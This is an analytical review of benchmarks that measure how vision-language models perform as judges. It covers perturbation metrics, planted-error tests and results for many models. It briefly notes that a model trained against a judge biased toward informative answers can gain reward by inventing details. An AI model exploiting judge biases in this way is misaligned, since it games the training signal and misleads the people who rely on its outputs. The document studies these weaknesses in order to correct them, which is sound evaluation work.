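The results use two measures. Let $y$ be the original score and $\hat{y}$ the score after the perturbation. Where the score should fall, Lee and colleagues use Bias-Deviation, which is the fall as a share of the largest possible fall:

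$$\text{BD}=\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}$$

They average this over all samples with an original score above 1. Where the score should stay the same, they use Bias-Conformity, which compares the change in either direction with the largest possible change:

$$\text{BC}=1-\frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{\max(y-1,\,10-y)}$$

Suppose the score falls from 9 to 7. The largest possible fall is 8 points, so BD is 2/8 = 0.25 if the image was blacked out, and BC is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 if only its colours were adjusted. Higher is better on both measures.

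Lee and colleagues tested 26 models, four of them with and without a reasoning phase before the answer. These are some of the results for perturbations that should lower the score, with the average over all nine in the last column:

| Judge | Black image | No question | Neither | Wrong question | Wrong image | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.278 | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.955 | 0.869 |
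| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 0.680 | 0.589 | 0.917 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.858 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without thinking | 0.539 | 0.571 | 0.838 | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.815 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.354 | 0.596 | 0.986 | 0.337 | 0.675 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.296 | 0.616 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.266 | 0.420 | 0.958 | 0.452 | 0.647 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.121 | 0.373 | 0.989 | 0.250 | 0.628 |

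With about 200 samples per column, the margin of error is at most 0.07, so the gaps between the top judges and GPT-5.1 are too large to be sampling noise. If every response had originally scored 9, a black image would have lowered the average to about 1.7 with Gemini 3 Pro, 3.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.5 with GPT-5.1. With neither an image nor a question, GPT-5.1's average would still have been 7.4.

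Nearly every judge notices a wrong question, but many overlook a wrong image. A judge can detect a wrong question by comparing two pieces of text. In one sample, the question asks whether a sum in a 1970s financial report matches the stated budget, and the perturbation replaces the report with a picture of elephants. The judge notes that the picture is unrelated, says that this doesn't affect the task, and gives credit for consistent arithmetic, even though all the numbers in the sum were supposed to come from the report.

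Thinking helps in most of the comparisons, but not for Qwen3-VL-8B. Larger size helps less reliably, since the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-Critic reacts less to a missing or wrong image than the 7-billion-parameter version does.

### What a constant score earns

The averages in the last column are less impressive than they look, because a judge that gives every response the same score, as long as it is above 1, would average 0.44. Since its score never changes, it gets 0 on the five perturbations that should lower the score and 1 on the other four, for an average of 4/9. The mean over all judges is 0.679, and the weakest, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averages 0.539, only about 0.1 more than the constant-score judge.

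A judge that draws every score at random from 1 to 10 is a useful second baseline. Its BD would average 0.40 over the nine perturbations. On the black image its BD would be 0.30, higher than that of o3 or GPT-5.1, because BD counts accidental falls in score but ignores accidental rises. Its BC would be only 0.53, so checking both measures would reveal the random scoring.

Variation between runs can also look like a small reaction. The variance of GPT-4.1 mini's scores between runs is 0.5, so two runs on the same inputs typically differ by about one point. For a response that first scored 8, this would produce a BD of roughly 0.06. GPT-4.1 mini's BD with a black image is 0.049, so it may not be reacting to the image change at all.

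Some real judges come close to giving a constant verdict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, showed judges a series of frames from a simple grid game, either combined in one picture or as separate images, and asked whether the player had reached the goal. GPT-5.4 always gave the same verdict in both formats, but it accepted only 6% of the successful games. It was consistent because it nearly always said that the player had failed.

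To catch this, Zhang and colleagues pair each successful game with one in which a small change to the game makes the same actions fail. The judge has to accept the first and reject the second. GPT-4o did so for 22% of pairs when the images were combined and 72% when they were separate. The reported percentages look like fractions of about 18 pairs, so only gaps as large as this one are very informative.

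The same design would work for image questions. In the parking example, darkening the photo slightly should not change the verdict, but changing the sign to read "Monday to Sunday" should reverse it.

### Whether a missing image should lower the score

BD treats the lowest possible score as the ideal reaction to a black image. But a black image only prevents the judge from checking the response and doesn't make the response worse, so a judge could sensibly react by estimating how good such responses usually are.

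Suppose half the responses deserve a 9 and the other half a 3, and only the image shows which are which. Without the image, a judge that gives its best estimate would score them all 6. The 9s would fall by 3 of 8 possible points, and the 3s would rise, which counts as 0. The average BD would be 0.19, almost exactly GPT-5.1's result. A low BD is therefore compatible with sensible behaviour, though this doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 reasons this way.

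Some responses are also easy to defend without the image. In one sample, the question is whether a logistics building is more likely to have a brick or metal facade, and the response is metal, because that is typical of warehouses. In another, the question is what the angle would be if one side of a triangle drawn in a circle were a diameter. The response is a right angle, with an explanation of the theorem, which is true whatever the picture shows.

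Deleting the question causes a similar difficulty. A response that correctly says a shirt tag reads "M" is still true of the image, but nobody can tell whether it answers the question. Gemini 3 Pro's low score of 0.278 on this perturbation is therefore less worrying than a low score with a black image would be.

A better reaction to missing evidence is to say that it is missing. Lee and colleagues tested this by letting three judges answer "N/A". They left these answers out of the scores, found that the averages changed little, and concluded that the original test was sound. But the averages hide how often the judges used the option. The last column below counts each "N/A" as a full fall and combines it with the scores on the remaining samples:

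| Judge | Missing input | BD when a number was required | "N/A" when allowed | BD if "N/A" counts as a full fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Image | 0.112 | 8.8% | 0.20 |
| | Question | 0.236 | 52.0% | 0.61 |
| | Both | 0.337 | 87.3% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with thinking | Image | 0.177 | 16.1% | 0.30 |
| | Question | 0.210 | 51.0% | 0.63 |
| | Both | 0.412 | 95.6% | 0.96 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | Image | 0.238 | 4.9% | 0.19 |
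| | Question | 0.266 | 3.9% | 0.18 |
| | Both | 0.420 | 20.1% | 0.39 |

GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL can identify when they have no context for judging a response, but the original test didn't show this because it required a number. Letting them decline hardly helps with the black image. GPT-5 mini still gives a number for 91% of these samples, usually close to the original one. This is the benchmark's strongest evidence that judges neglect the image.

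The perturbations that should leave the score unchanged have a weakness too. The visual transformation test mirrors some images and turns others upside down. A mirrored parking sign is hard to read, and a question about the right half of a diagram may have a different answer once the diagram is mirrored. Some of the score changes that count against the judges may therefore be justified.

The benchmark also tests scores, whereas most datasets in this field test pairs. A change in scores doesn't show whether the judge's preference between two responses has changed. Removing the image could lower a judge's scores from 9 and 6 to 5 and 2 without changing the winner, while a shift from 9 and 8 to 8 and 9 would reverse the verdict even though each score moved by only one point. Lee and colleagues did run small pairwise tests, with 200 samples and five judges. The judges differed widely in position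 consistency, and they were even more easily swayed when one response was a copy of the other with added filler.

### Judging pairs without the image

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, removed the image from two pairwise benchmarks and measured how much accuracy fell:

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
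|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 |

The image adds at most 4 points, and on one benchmark LLaVA-1.6-34B does slightly better without it. In 2024, GPT-4V similarly matched nearly as many labels from the text alone as it did with a description of the image.

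Zou and colleagues attribute this to informativeness bias, a preference for the answer that offers more explanation, facts or context. In their main example, someone asks for the name of a park. One answer is that the image doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and adds that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge picks the second answer, although the same model answers that the name can't be determined when given the question directly. The model can recognize what is in the image but doesn't use this when judging.

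To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image or considering correctness. They then compared a judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer with its accuracy on the other pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge on MLLM-as-a-Judge, accuracy is 59.0 points lower on the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer.

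People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of these pairs. If $a$ is GPT-4o's accuracy on the other 68%, its overall accuracy is

$$0.68a+0.32(a-59.0)=66.5$$

This gives an accuracy of about 85% when the more informative answer is also the preferred one, and 26% when it isn't. With equal numbers of both kinds, accuracy would be about 56%, close to the roughly 55% that Zou and colleagues found when they balanced the data.

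The 32% also implies that always picking the answer GPT-4o considers more informative would match 68% of the labels, more than any of the judges tested with the image. Leaning towards informative answers is therefore reasonable when a judge is uncertain and the goal is to match as many labels as possible. But it becomes harmful when the judge is used to train another model, which can learn to earn rewards by inventing details.

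The bias is related to length, but making the answers equally long only reduces it. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, equalizing length lowered GPT-4o's gap from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7, so the length filters that many datasets use would leave much of the bias in place. GPT-4o's gap may be somewhat too high because GPT-4o also decided which answers were informative, but this can't fully explain the gap, since LLaVA-1.6-34B's is just as large.

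They propose a remedy called BIRCH. The judge first rewrites the candidate answers, using the image to correct errors and remove unsupported claims. It then compares both originals with the corrected version. In the parking example, the corrected answer would say that the two-hour limit doesn't apply on Sundays, and Response B would clearly contradict it. The corrected answer is about as detailed as the candidates, so the judge can also use it to confirm true details rather than penalise them.

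In the best cases among eight judges on two benchmarks, BIRCH reduced the bias by 17% and raised accuracy by 9.8%. Even a reduction of 17 percentage points would leave GPT-4o with a gap of more than 40 points. Like ATOM's checks, BIRCH's corrected answer is limited by how accurately the judge reads the image.

### Predicting the label from who wrote the text

Judges can also exploit cues in the dataset. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audits EmoPrefer, a dataset of paired descriptions of the emotions in a video. People picked the better description in each pair, and a judge is supposed to predict their choice by watching and listening to the video. The audit covers 1,625 pairs without ties, with descriptions written by seven models.

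The auditors trained a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, on nothing but the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them. They compared it with 7-billion-parameter judges trained on the same labels. The figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and can be read roughly like accuracy:

| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length | 552 pairs where the label contradicts the writers' usual ranking |
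|---|---|---|---|
| Length and writer only | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Judge that reads the text | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Judge with text, 12 video frames and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |

On pairs of similar length, the judge given the video with its audio scored 65.3, compared with 65.6 for the judge given only the descriptions. The statistical model, which read no text, scored nearly as high.

This works because the writers' win rates range from 32% to 79%, and each pair has two different writers. Always picking the writer with the better record matches 66% of the labels. The judges don't get the writers' names, but a simple word-count classifier can identify the writer from the text 99.5% of the time. When a label contradicts the usual ranking, trained judges still pick the usual winner 63% to 80% of the time.

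The last column does show some effect of the video. The judge with video and sound scores 7 points higher there than the text judge, or about 39 more correct verdicts. But its overall score is only 0.3 points higher, or about 5 verdicts, so it must have gotten roughly 34 fewer right on the other pairs. The video seems to have made the judge less dependent on the writer's style without making it better at choosing the right description.

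A score of about 66 on this dataset is no evidence that a judge used the video. But the audit doesn't prove that video is useless for this task. With 310 pairs, a gain of a few points could easily go unnoticed, and stronger judges might use the video better. Each label also came from one annotator, so part of the shortfall may be noise that no judge can predict.

Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the wins within each combination of writers, so that a writer's name no longer predicts the label. They also recommend strict length control, several annotators per pair, and a separate score for pairs that contradict the usual ranking. Developers of image datasets could easily run the same check before publishing, particularly if their pairs combine responses from strong and weak models.

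### Images that should make no difference

A judge should also ignore irrelevant images. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not What the Image Shows* with 200 English sentences that contain phrases like "kick the bucket", which can be literal or figurative. The judge chooses one of four labels for how the phrase is used, from fully figurative to fully literal, and is instructed to decide from the sentence alone.

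Each judge labelled every sentence without an image, with an image of the correct meaning, and with an image of the opposite meaning. Across thirteen judges, adding the correct image changed 20.5% of labels, and adding the misleading one changed 19.4%. As a control, the researchers kept the image but deleted the instruction to ignore it, which had a smaller effect, changing 11.6% of labels. Among the seven stronger judges, GPT-5.2 changed the fewest labels, but it still changed about one in ten.

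When a judge gave different labels with the correct and misleading images, the label moved in the expected direction, towards the meaning shown in the misleading image, only 37% of the time. Agreement with human labels was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with the correct one and 54.7% with the misleading one. The images changed many answers, but about as many became right as became wrong.

Results by Lee and colleagues suggest that even a blank image can have this effect. For GPT-5 mini, adding a blank image to a text-only question gave a BC of 0.948, the same as adding an unrelated photo. For Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-Critic-7B, the photo caused somewhat more change than the blank image, so its content mattered too.

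The idiom study also affects how to interpret the small differences that Zou and colleagues found. If removing the image barely changes a judge's accuracy, the judge may have ignored the image or used it badly. Suppose adding the images changes the verdict on 20% of pairs, from wrong to right on 11% and from right to wrong on 9%. Accuracy then rises by only 2 points. Researchers should therefore report the share of changed verdicts along with the change in accuracy.

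### Making the judge describe the image first

Many developers would reply that judges neglect the image only because nothing requires them to use it. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) built a judge around this idea. They cite research showing that models attend less to the image as they write more text. A judge that writes a long analysis before scoring may therefore hardly use the image when it assigns the scores.

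MJ1 has to work in a fixed order. It describes the images, lists the claims in each response, checks every claim against its description, assesses both responses on criteria for the task, and gives them two different scores from 1 to 10. For the parking question, its description would include "Monday to Saturday", so Response B's claim that the limit applies every day would fail the check.

The instructions alone raised the untrained base model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 image-editing pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2, and from 53.4% to 55.1% on 500 reasoning pairs. The second gain could easily be due to chance, and the first is also uncertain with so few pairs.

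After training, MJ1, which uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, reached 77.0% on the full benchmark, about a point above Gemini 3 Pro. The lead is small enough to be due to chance, but matching such a large model is impressive. The score combines the effects of the fixed order, fine-tuning on example analyses and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the judge gained from looking at the image.

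Part of the training rewards position consistency. The developers swap the two responses along with the corresponding parts of the analysis, have the model redo its assessment and scores, and reward it if the winner stays the same. Before they added this reward, the model picked the first response about twice as often as the second, and afterwards it picked each almost equally often. But a judge that always prefers the longer response would also earn this reward, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle write a consistent analysis that has nothing to do with the image.

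They also tested the untrained model with blank images and with images from other samples. Accuracy fell close to chance in both cases, a much larger drop than Zou and colleagues found. However, half of the test consists of image-editing pairs, where the responses themselves are images, so replacing them removes most of what the judge is supposed to compare. A more informative test would use only text responses and the trained judge.

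Lee and colleagues tried a similar remedy by changing only the prompt, telling judges to break the task into criteria and inspect the question, image and response separately before giving a score. With a black image, GPT-5 mini's BD rose from 0.111 to 0.372, and LLaVA-Critic-7B's from 0.238 to 0.453. Both still gave many responses a good score without seeing the image. GPT-5 mini also got worse at noticing a wrong question, with its BD falling from 0.995 to 0.852, and its scores became slightly less stable under changes that shouldn't affect them.

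## Testing whether judges notice known errors

Changing the image or the question shows whether a judge uses them. Researchers can also leave both alone, insert one defined error into a good response and check whether the judge reacts. Nobody has to vote on which version is better, because the altered one is worse by construction. This holds only if the inserted error is real and the original response was sound.

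### One changed number

Suppose a photo shows three dogs on a rug, and the caption reads "Three dogs are asleep on a red rug by the fire." The researchers change "three" to "four" and leave the rest alone. They can then test a judge in three ways:

| Format | What the judge reads | It passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Each caption in a separate request | Gives the altered caption a lower score |
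| Comparison | Both captions together | Picks the original |
| Diagnosis | The altered caption and a list of error types | Names the wrong count |

The two captions have the same length and style, so a judge can't find the error by preferring longer or more polished text. If the judge fails, the researchers know which error it missed. The captions are equally clear, so a judge that also lowers the clarity score of the caption with the error is showing a halo effect.

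A good test also includes a harmless change, such as "On a red rug by the fire, three dogs are asleep." A judge that marks this version down too is reacting to the edit rather than the error.

A planted error can turn out to be correct. If "three dogs" in a caption is changed to "four dogs", but a fourth dog is lying half hidden behind a chair, the change corrects the caption and the label is backwards, so someone still has to check the picture.

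### Four thousand altered outputs

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, used this method to build a benchmark called FOCUS. They took 600 questions about images and 750 prompts for image generation from existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original answers, and Gemini 3 Pro Image drew the original pictures. The same two models then inserted the errors:

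| Category | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Text about images* | | |
| Visual grounding | 500 | Strawberries become raspberries |
| Semantic interpretation | 178 | A kimono becomes a sari |
| Visual reasoning | 388 | A rising chart becomes a falling one |
| Long-form writing | 187 | A story about a sunny beach mentions snow |
| *Generated images* | | |
| Visual fidelity | 510 | A matte vase turns glossy |
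| Scene coherence | 525 | A digital meter appears in a Victorian laboratory |
| Physical plausibility | 477 | A bowling ball no longer dents a trampoline |
| Text rendering | 332 | "RESERVED" becomes "RESERVEB" |

Annotators, including some of the researchers, compared each altered output with its original in a tool that highlighted the changed words or showed the two pictures side by side. They kept errors that were subtle but deserved a lower score, and discarded absurd or badly executed ones. They put another 992 changes, such as paraphrases, in a separate group because a judge should not penalise them. Khan and colleagues report no agreement rates for these decisions.

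Some labels depend more on judgment than the method suggests. In 174 of the 1,253 text errors, the altered answer loses detail or nuance. One replaces "orange tabby cat" with "animal", which is vaguer but still true. Some published examples also don't fit their error type. The example for misordered steps swaps the evidence about a cat and a dog, and the example for idioms taken literally has no idiom in the prompt. The results for whole categories are therefore more trustworthy than results for single error types would be.

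### What the FOCUS judges missed

Khan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. They counted a judge as failing in single scoring if its score didn't change, in pairwise comparison if it didn't pick the original alone, and in scoring against a reference if it gave the altered output full marks.

The table averages the four judges. A perfect judge would have 0% in the error columns and 100% in the columns for harmless changes. Some prompts asked for a separate verdict on each aspect, such as completeness or visual grounding:

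| Format | Text: errors with no effect | Text: harmless changes with no effect | Images: errors with no effect | Images: harmless changes with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 40% | 46% | 52% | 62% |
| Single scores by aspect | 28% | 33% | 39% | 49% |
| Comparison | 16% | 15% | 33% | 28% |
| Comparison by aspect | 14% | 15% | 23% | 14% |
| Score against a reference | 19% | 23% | 27% | 34% |

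The judges miss more errors in generated images than in text about images, whatever the format. Six failure rates exceed 50%, all from scoring single generated images. The highest, 56.3%, is for Claude Opus 4.6 with a general scoring rubric. For text about images, the highest is 47.6%, also for Claude with that rubric. The errors in the two groups are not matched for difficulty, so part of the gap may come from the choice of errors. For example, noticing that a vase is glossy is probably harder than noticing that a text says "raspberries".

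The results for harmless changes weaken Khan and colleagues' conclusion that pairwise comparison is the most reliable format. When the judges score texts one at a time, they react to 60% of the errors but also to 54% of the harmless changes. In pairwise comparison, they treat an original and a harmless rewording as equal in at most about 15% of cases. If Khan and colleagues counted both groups in the same way, the judges picked the original over a harmless rewording about as often as over a version with a real error.

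One possible reason is that the edits leave traces that make the original read better. Another is that some of the "harmless" changes were failed attempts to insert an error, and a strict judge might reasonably object to them. Choosing between two equally good responses does no harm to a developer who only wants the best one, but it is a serious problem for a test of whether judges notice errors, because a judge may pick the original for a reason unrelated to the error.

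Like some measures in MM-JudgeBias, the single-score measure rewards random scoring. It counts any change of score as a detection, even a rise, so a judge that gave random scores from 1 to 5 would fail only 20% of the time, less often than any of the four judges did in this format. Scoring by aspect makes false detections more likely, since a judge fails only if its scores on all the relevant aspects stay the same. If each score had an independent 10% chance of changing by accident, three scores would produce a false detection 27% of the time.

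When judges scored text outputs one at a time, they had the most trouble detecting errors in visual grounding and semantic interpretation. They missed considerably fewer of these errors when comparing outputs in pairs. In generated images, judges did worst on physical plausibility and best on scene coherence, where faults are easy to see. With a reference image, errors in rendered text were surprisingly hard to detect.

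The reference test was easier than it would be in practice, because the altered answer differed from the reference only in the error. When Khan and colleagues used a newly generated reference, Gemini's failure rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% on text but fell from 21.7% to 16.5% on images. More reasoning didn't consistently help. In pairwise comparison by aspect, the judges did better with a low or medium reasoning budget than with the high one used for the main results.

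### Naming an error without lowering the score

A judge's score may not match its explanation. For example, the judge might write that a caption mentions four dogs although the photo shows three, then give that caption the same score as the correct version.

To find out how often the judge mentioned an error without penalising it, Khan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the Gemini judge's explanations for any mention of a mistake. Counting these mentions as detections improved the results only slightly, though more in single scoring than in pairwise comparison, where the verdict mostly matched the explanation. In most failures, the explanation mentioned no error at all. Cases where the judge mentioned the planted error but didn't penalise it may be even rarer than these results suggest, because an explanation counted even if it complained about something else.

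A mismatch can arise because the scoring scale is too coarse, even when the judge hasn't contradicted itself. On a five-point scale, the original caption might get a 4 because it leaves out the fireplace tools, and the altered one a 4 because of the wrong count. Each score fits its explanation, but the scores don't show that the altered caption is worse. A finer scale or a direct comparison would help here, but not when a judge notices a serious error and still gives full marks.

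Whether a judge lowers its score for an error it describes matters most when the judge serves as a reward model. A person can still learn about the error from the explanation, but training usually uses only the score, so it won't discourage an error that doesn't lower the score.

### Errors in assistance for blind people

A sighted user can often check an answer against the image. A blind user often can't, so a judge of such answers has to catch errors that the user would not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VIABLE*, tested judges on answers about short videos of three kinds: outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands manipulating objects. They defined twelve failure modes:

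| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Perception | Wrong object or attribute; wrong position; misread text or missed detail; important visible information left out |
| Cognition | Steps missing or out of order; a guess stated as fact; self-contradiction |
| Action | Unsafe advice; no usable instruction; no request for a clearer view when the scene is ambiguous |
| Interaction | Padding; an answer cut off too early |

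Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted one failure into about 100,000 answers and two failures into another 122,000, following human-written definitions and examples. Two of the researchers checked 200 samples. They found the intended failure in 94.8% and an additional failure in 6.8%. Even a perfect judge would therefore lose a few points, far too few to explain the results.

The judge reads the altered answer and names up to two failure modes from the list. With one planted failure, it passes if either choice is correct. Zhao and colleagues also showed judges the original and an altered version together, in both orders. In this table, the chance figures assume two random choices from the twelve modes, or a coin flip for each comparison:

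| Judge | One failure: named | Two failures: both named | Two failures: at least one named | Picks the original in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7% | 1.5% | 31.8% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 14.9% | 1.2% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.0% | 3.4% | 45.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6% | 3.7% | 46.9% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.9% | 15.0% | 68.7% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.6% | 20.6% | 78.9% | 65.4% |

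The small open models perform close to chance. GPT-5.4 is far above chance but still fails to name nearly half of the single failures. When an answer contains two planted failures, the judge names both 20.6% of the time and at least one 78.9% of the time. That averages to about one failure named per answer, or half of those planted, which is close to the rate for single failures. The 20.6% is therefore low mostly because the judge has to name two failures correctly.

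Even the two strongest judges had trouble noticing when an answer omitted information, contradicted itself or failed to ask for a clearer view. A judge can spot a wrong colour by checking a phrase against the video, but to spot an omission it has to work out what the answer should have included.

Naming a failure is also harder than noticing it, because the failure modes overlap. An answer that fails to mention an obstacle on the path omits important visible information, but it also counts as unsafe advice, which by definition includes omitting a necessary warning. A judge that names only unsafe advice would be marked wrong if the planted failure was an omission. The low accuracy therefore reflects both failures the judges missed and failures they noticed but named differently.

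One probe padded the altered answer with 114 to 138 characters that had no value for the user, so a preference for the padded version is clear evidence of length bias. GPT-5.4 preferred it in both orders in only 2.9% of pairs, while MiniCPM-V4.5-8B did so in 80.3%.

Another probe paired the dataset's reference answer with one the judge had written itself. GPT-5.4 chose its own answer in 94.2% of pairs, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as self-preference. But nobody had deliberately made GPT-5.4's answers worse, and they may often have been better than the references. Without labels from people who compared the two answers, we can't tell how much of the 94.2% is due to bias.

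Training Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 examples of planted failures raised its accuracy on single failures in the indoor videos only from 23.7% to 23.9%. Giving the same model tools that detect objects and estimate distances, and a fixed sequence of checks, raised it to 30.0%. GPT-5.4 improved by 2 to 6 points with the same help. This suggests that the judges need visual evidence and a method for checking it more than they need examples of errors.

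### M-JudgeBench

M-JudgeBench, introduced in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, has 3,712 response pairs in ten subtasks. Only three subtasks, with 738 pairs, use planted errors. The others compare a correct solution with an incorrect one, and an answer key provides the label.

The developers also trained their own judges, called M-Judger. They used a tree search to generate short and long solutions, some correct and some not, and combined pairs of these with ordinary preference data. This table shows accuracy by subtask, with pair counts inferred from the published percentages:

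| Subtask | Pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5, with thinking | Qwen3-VL-8B | M-Judger, trained from Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparing reasoning* | | | | | |
| Short solutions, same model | 326 | 73.6 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 66.3 |
| Short solutions, different models | 297 | 87.2 | 67.7 | 80.8 | 76.4 |
| Long solutions, same model | 337 | 70.0 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 66.2 |
| Long solutions, different models | 404 | 72.5 | 62.6 | 61.9 | 63.9 |
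| *Avoiding length bias* | | | | | |
| Bare correct answer against a wrong solution | 960 | 23.3 | 20.6 | 2.7 | 35.6 |
| Short correct solution against a long wrong one | 325 | 61.2 | 47.4 | 65.2 | 73.2 |
| Long correct solution against a short wrong one | 325 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 52.0 | 51.4 |
| *Planted errors in the process* | | | | | |
| Misread image | 248 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| Faulty logic | 238 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
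| Spelling, copying and similar slips | 252 | 92.5 | 82.1 | 76.6 | 83.7 |
| Overall | 3,712 | 64.8 | 56.6 | 50.8 | 62.9 |

(The main text of the paper gives M-Judger 62.4 overall.)

The bare-answer subtask dominates the overall scores. It pairs a correct final answer that has no reasoning with a full but incorrect solution. The developers attribute the poor results to the judges' preference for detailed reasoning. However, they built these pairs from questions that every model writing the solutions, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had failed. A judge may instead pick the wrong solution because it can't solve the problem.

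About three quarters of M-Judger's overall gain comes from this subtask. The model probably became less biased against bare answers. It is less likely to have learned to solve that many more hard questions, since it improved much less at comparing full solutions. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, an old and much weaker model, scores 35.5% on the same subtask without any training as a judge.

The other two length subtasks are more informative when read together, because their average shows how well a judge does when length is no help. After training on only the ordinary preference data, the base model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 97.9% when the short solution was correct and 6.5% when the long one was, because it had learned to pick the shorter solution almost every time. For the 8-billion-parameter model, M-Judger training raised the average modestly, from 58.6% to 62.3%.

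On VL-RewardBench, the same training raised accuracy from 63.9% to 80.8%, though the ordinary preference data alone had already brought it to 77.2%. On Multimodal RewardBench without the safety questions, accuracy stayed at about 65.5%. The paper claims the best performance on all three benchmarks, but its table lists another judge, R1-Reward, at 80.1% on Multimodal RewardBench.

### Why the planted errors in M-JudgeBench look easy

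For the process subtasks, a model inserted an error into a correct solution without changing the final answer. Strong judges find nearly all of the misread images and faulty steps. This seems to contradict the results from FOCUS and VIABLE, though the published examples may explain the difference.

One solution is about a family tree that shows how a disease is inherited. The altered version turns an affected daughter into a son in the first step, but the same person is still female in later steps. A judge can catch the contradiction without looking at the picture, although the benchmark classifies it as an error of visual perception.

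In another example, a solution identifies a mitochondrion from its membranes and shape. The altered version makes a false claim about the membranes, but it is also longer and full of hedges about unusual conditions and possible confusion with other structures. A judge that prefers short, confident text would choose the original without noticing the false claim.

The instructions called for small changes that people would hardly notice, but the paper reports no human check of the results. None of the three benchmarks reports a text-only control, which would show how many pairs the judges can solve without the image.

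### Planted errors compared with human labels

When a judge disagrees with an overall human label, researchers can't tell which difference between the responses caused the disagreement. If they instead plant an error in a copy of a response, the two versions differ only in that error. This also avoids relying on the preferences of annotators, who may share a judge's bias toward longer or more confident answers.

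But planting an error doesn't measure how much that error should count. In the dog example, suppose another caption gets the number right but leaves out the rug, the fire and the fact that the dogs are asleep. Some people would prefer the detailed caption despite its mistake, and only human labels can show how often. A judge has to make such trade-offs whenever it compares two ordinary responses.

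Planted errors are also unusually easy to find in pairs, because the two texts are nearly identical and the judge only has to check the words that differ against the image. Independently written answers differ in almost every sentence, so a high score on planted pairs may overstate how well a judge finds errors in ordinary comparisons. In single scoring, the judge has no second text to compare, which may partly explain why this method produces more failures in FOCUS.

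Planted errors may differ from natural ones. A natural error might occur because a sign is too blurry for the model to read. To plant an error, a model starts from a correct answer, usually about an image that some model or person could read. These tests therefore probably underrepresent the hardest images, on which a judge is most likely to share the model's mistake. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that natural failures may be subtler, more varied and more entangled with each other.

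A judge's detection rate also depends on the mix of errors in the test. Suppose a judge detects 90% of wrong counts and 50% of omissions. On a test with equal numbers of each, it detects 70% of the errors. If four fifths of the errors in actual use are omissions, it detects only 58%. Researchers can correct for this by labelling a sample of natural responses and weighting the planted errors to match, but they have to find the natural errors first.

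Judges may be detecting traces left by the model that inserted the errors, and this is the hardest problem to rule out. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both the answers and the errors in the text part of FOCUS, and it was the best pairwise judge there. It may have recognised its own original wording, or it may just be the best judge. In VIABLE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted the failures, but GPT-5.4 was better than Claude at naming them. The failed attempt to train Qwen3-VL-8B on VIABLE is also some evidence against obvious traces, since 10,000 examples should have been enough for it to learn a telltale phrase for each failure mode.

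An easy safeguard is to have the same model make a harmless change to every original. Both versions then carry similar traces of editing, and the judge has to prefer the harmless version to the one with the error. For the caption, the judge would compare "On a red rug by the fire, three dogs are asleep" with "Four dogs are asleep on a red rug by the fire." FOCUS already contains harmless changes, but its judges compared them only with the originals.

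## What a benchmark score predicts about practical use

Developers use judges to rank models, pick the best of several responses, and supply the reward in training. A mistake that is harmless in one of these uses can be seriously harmful in another, so a single accuracy figure can't predict how well a judge will work in all three.

### Which errors matter for which job

In a hypothetical example, Judge R picks the wrong response in a random 30% of pairs. Judge S's only mistake is that it always prefers a response with an invented detail to one without. Model A invents a detail in 5% of its responses and Model B in 20%, and the models are otherwise equally good.

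| | Judge R | Judge S |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs of responses from Model A | 70% | 90.5% |
| Questions on which Model A seems to beat Model B (true share: 57.5%) | 53% | 42.5% |
| Chance that the pick from 16 Model A responses has an invented detail | Under 5% | 56% |
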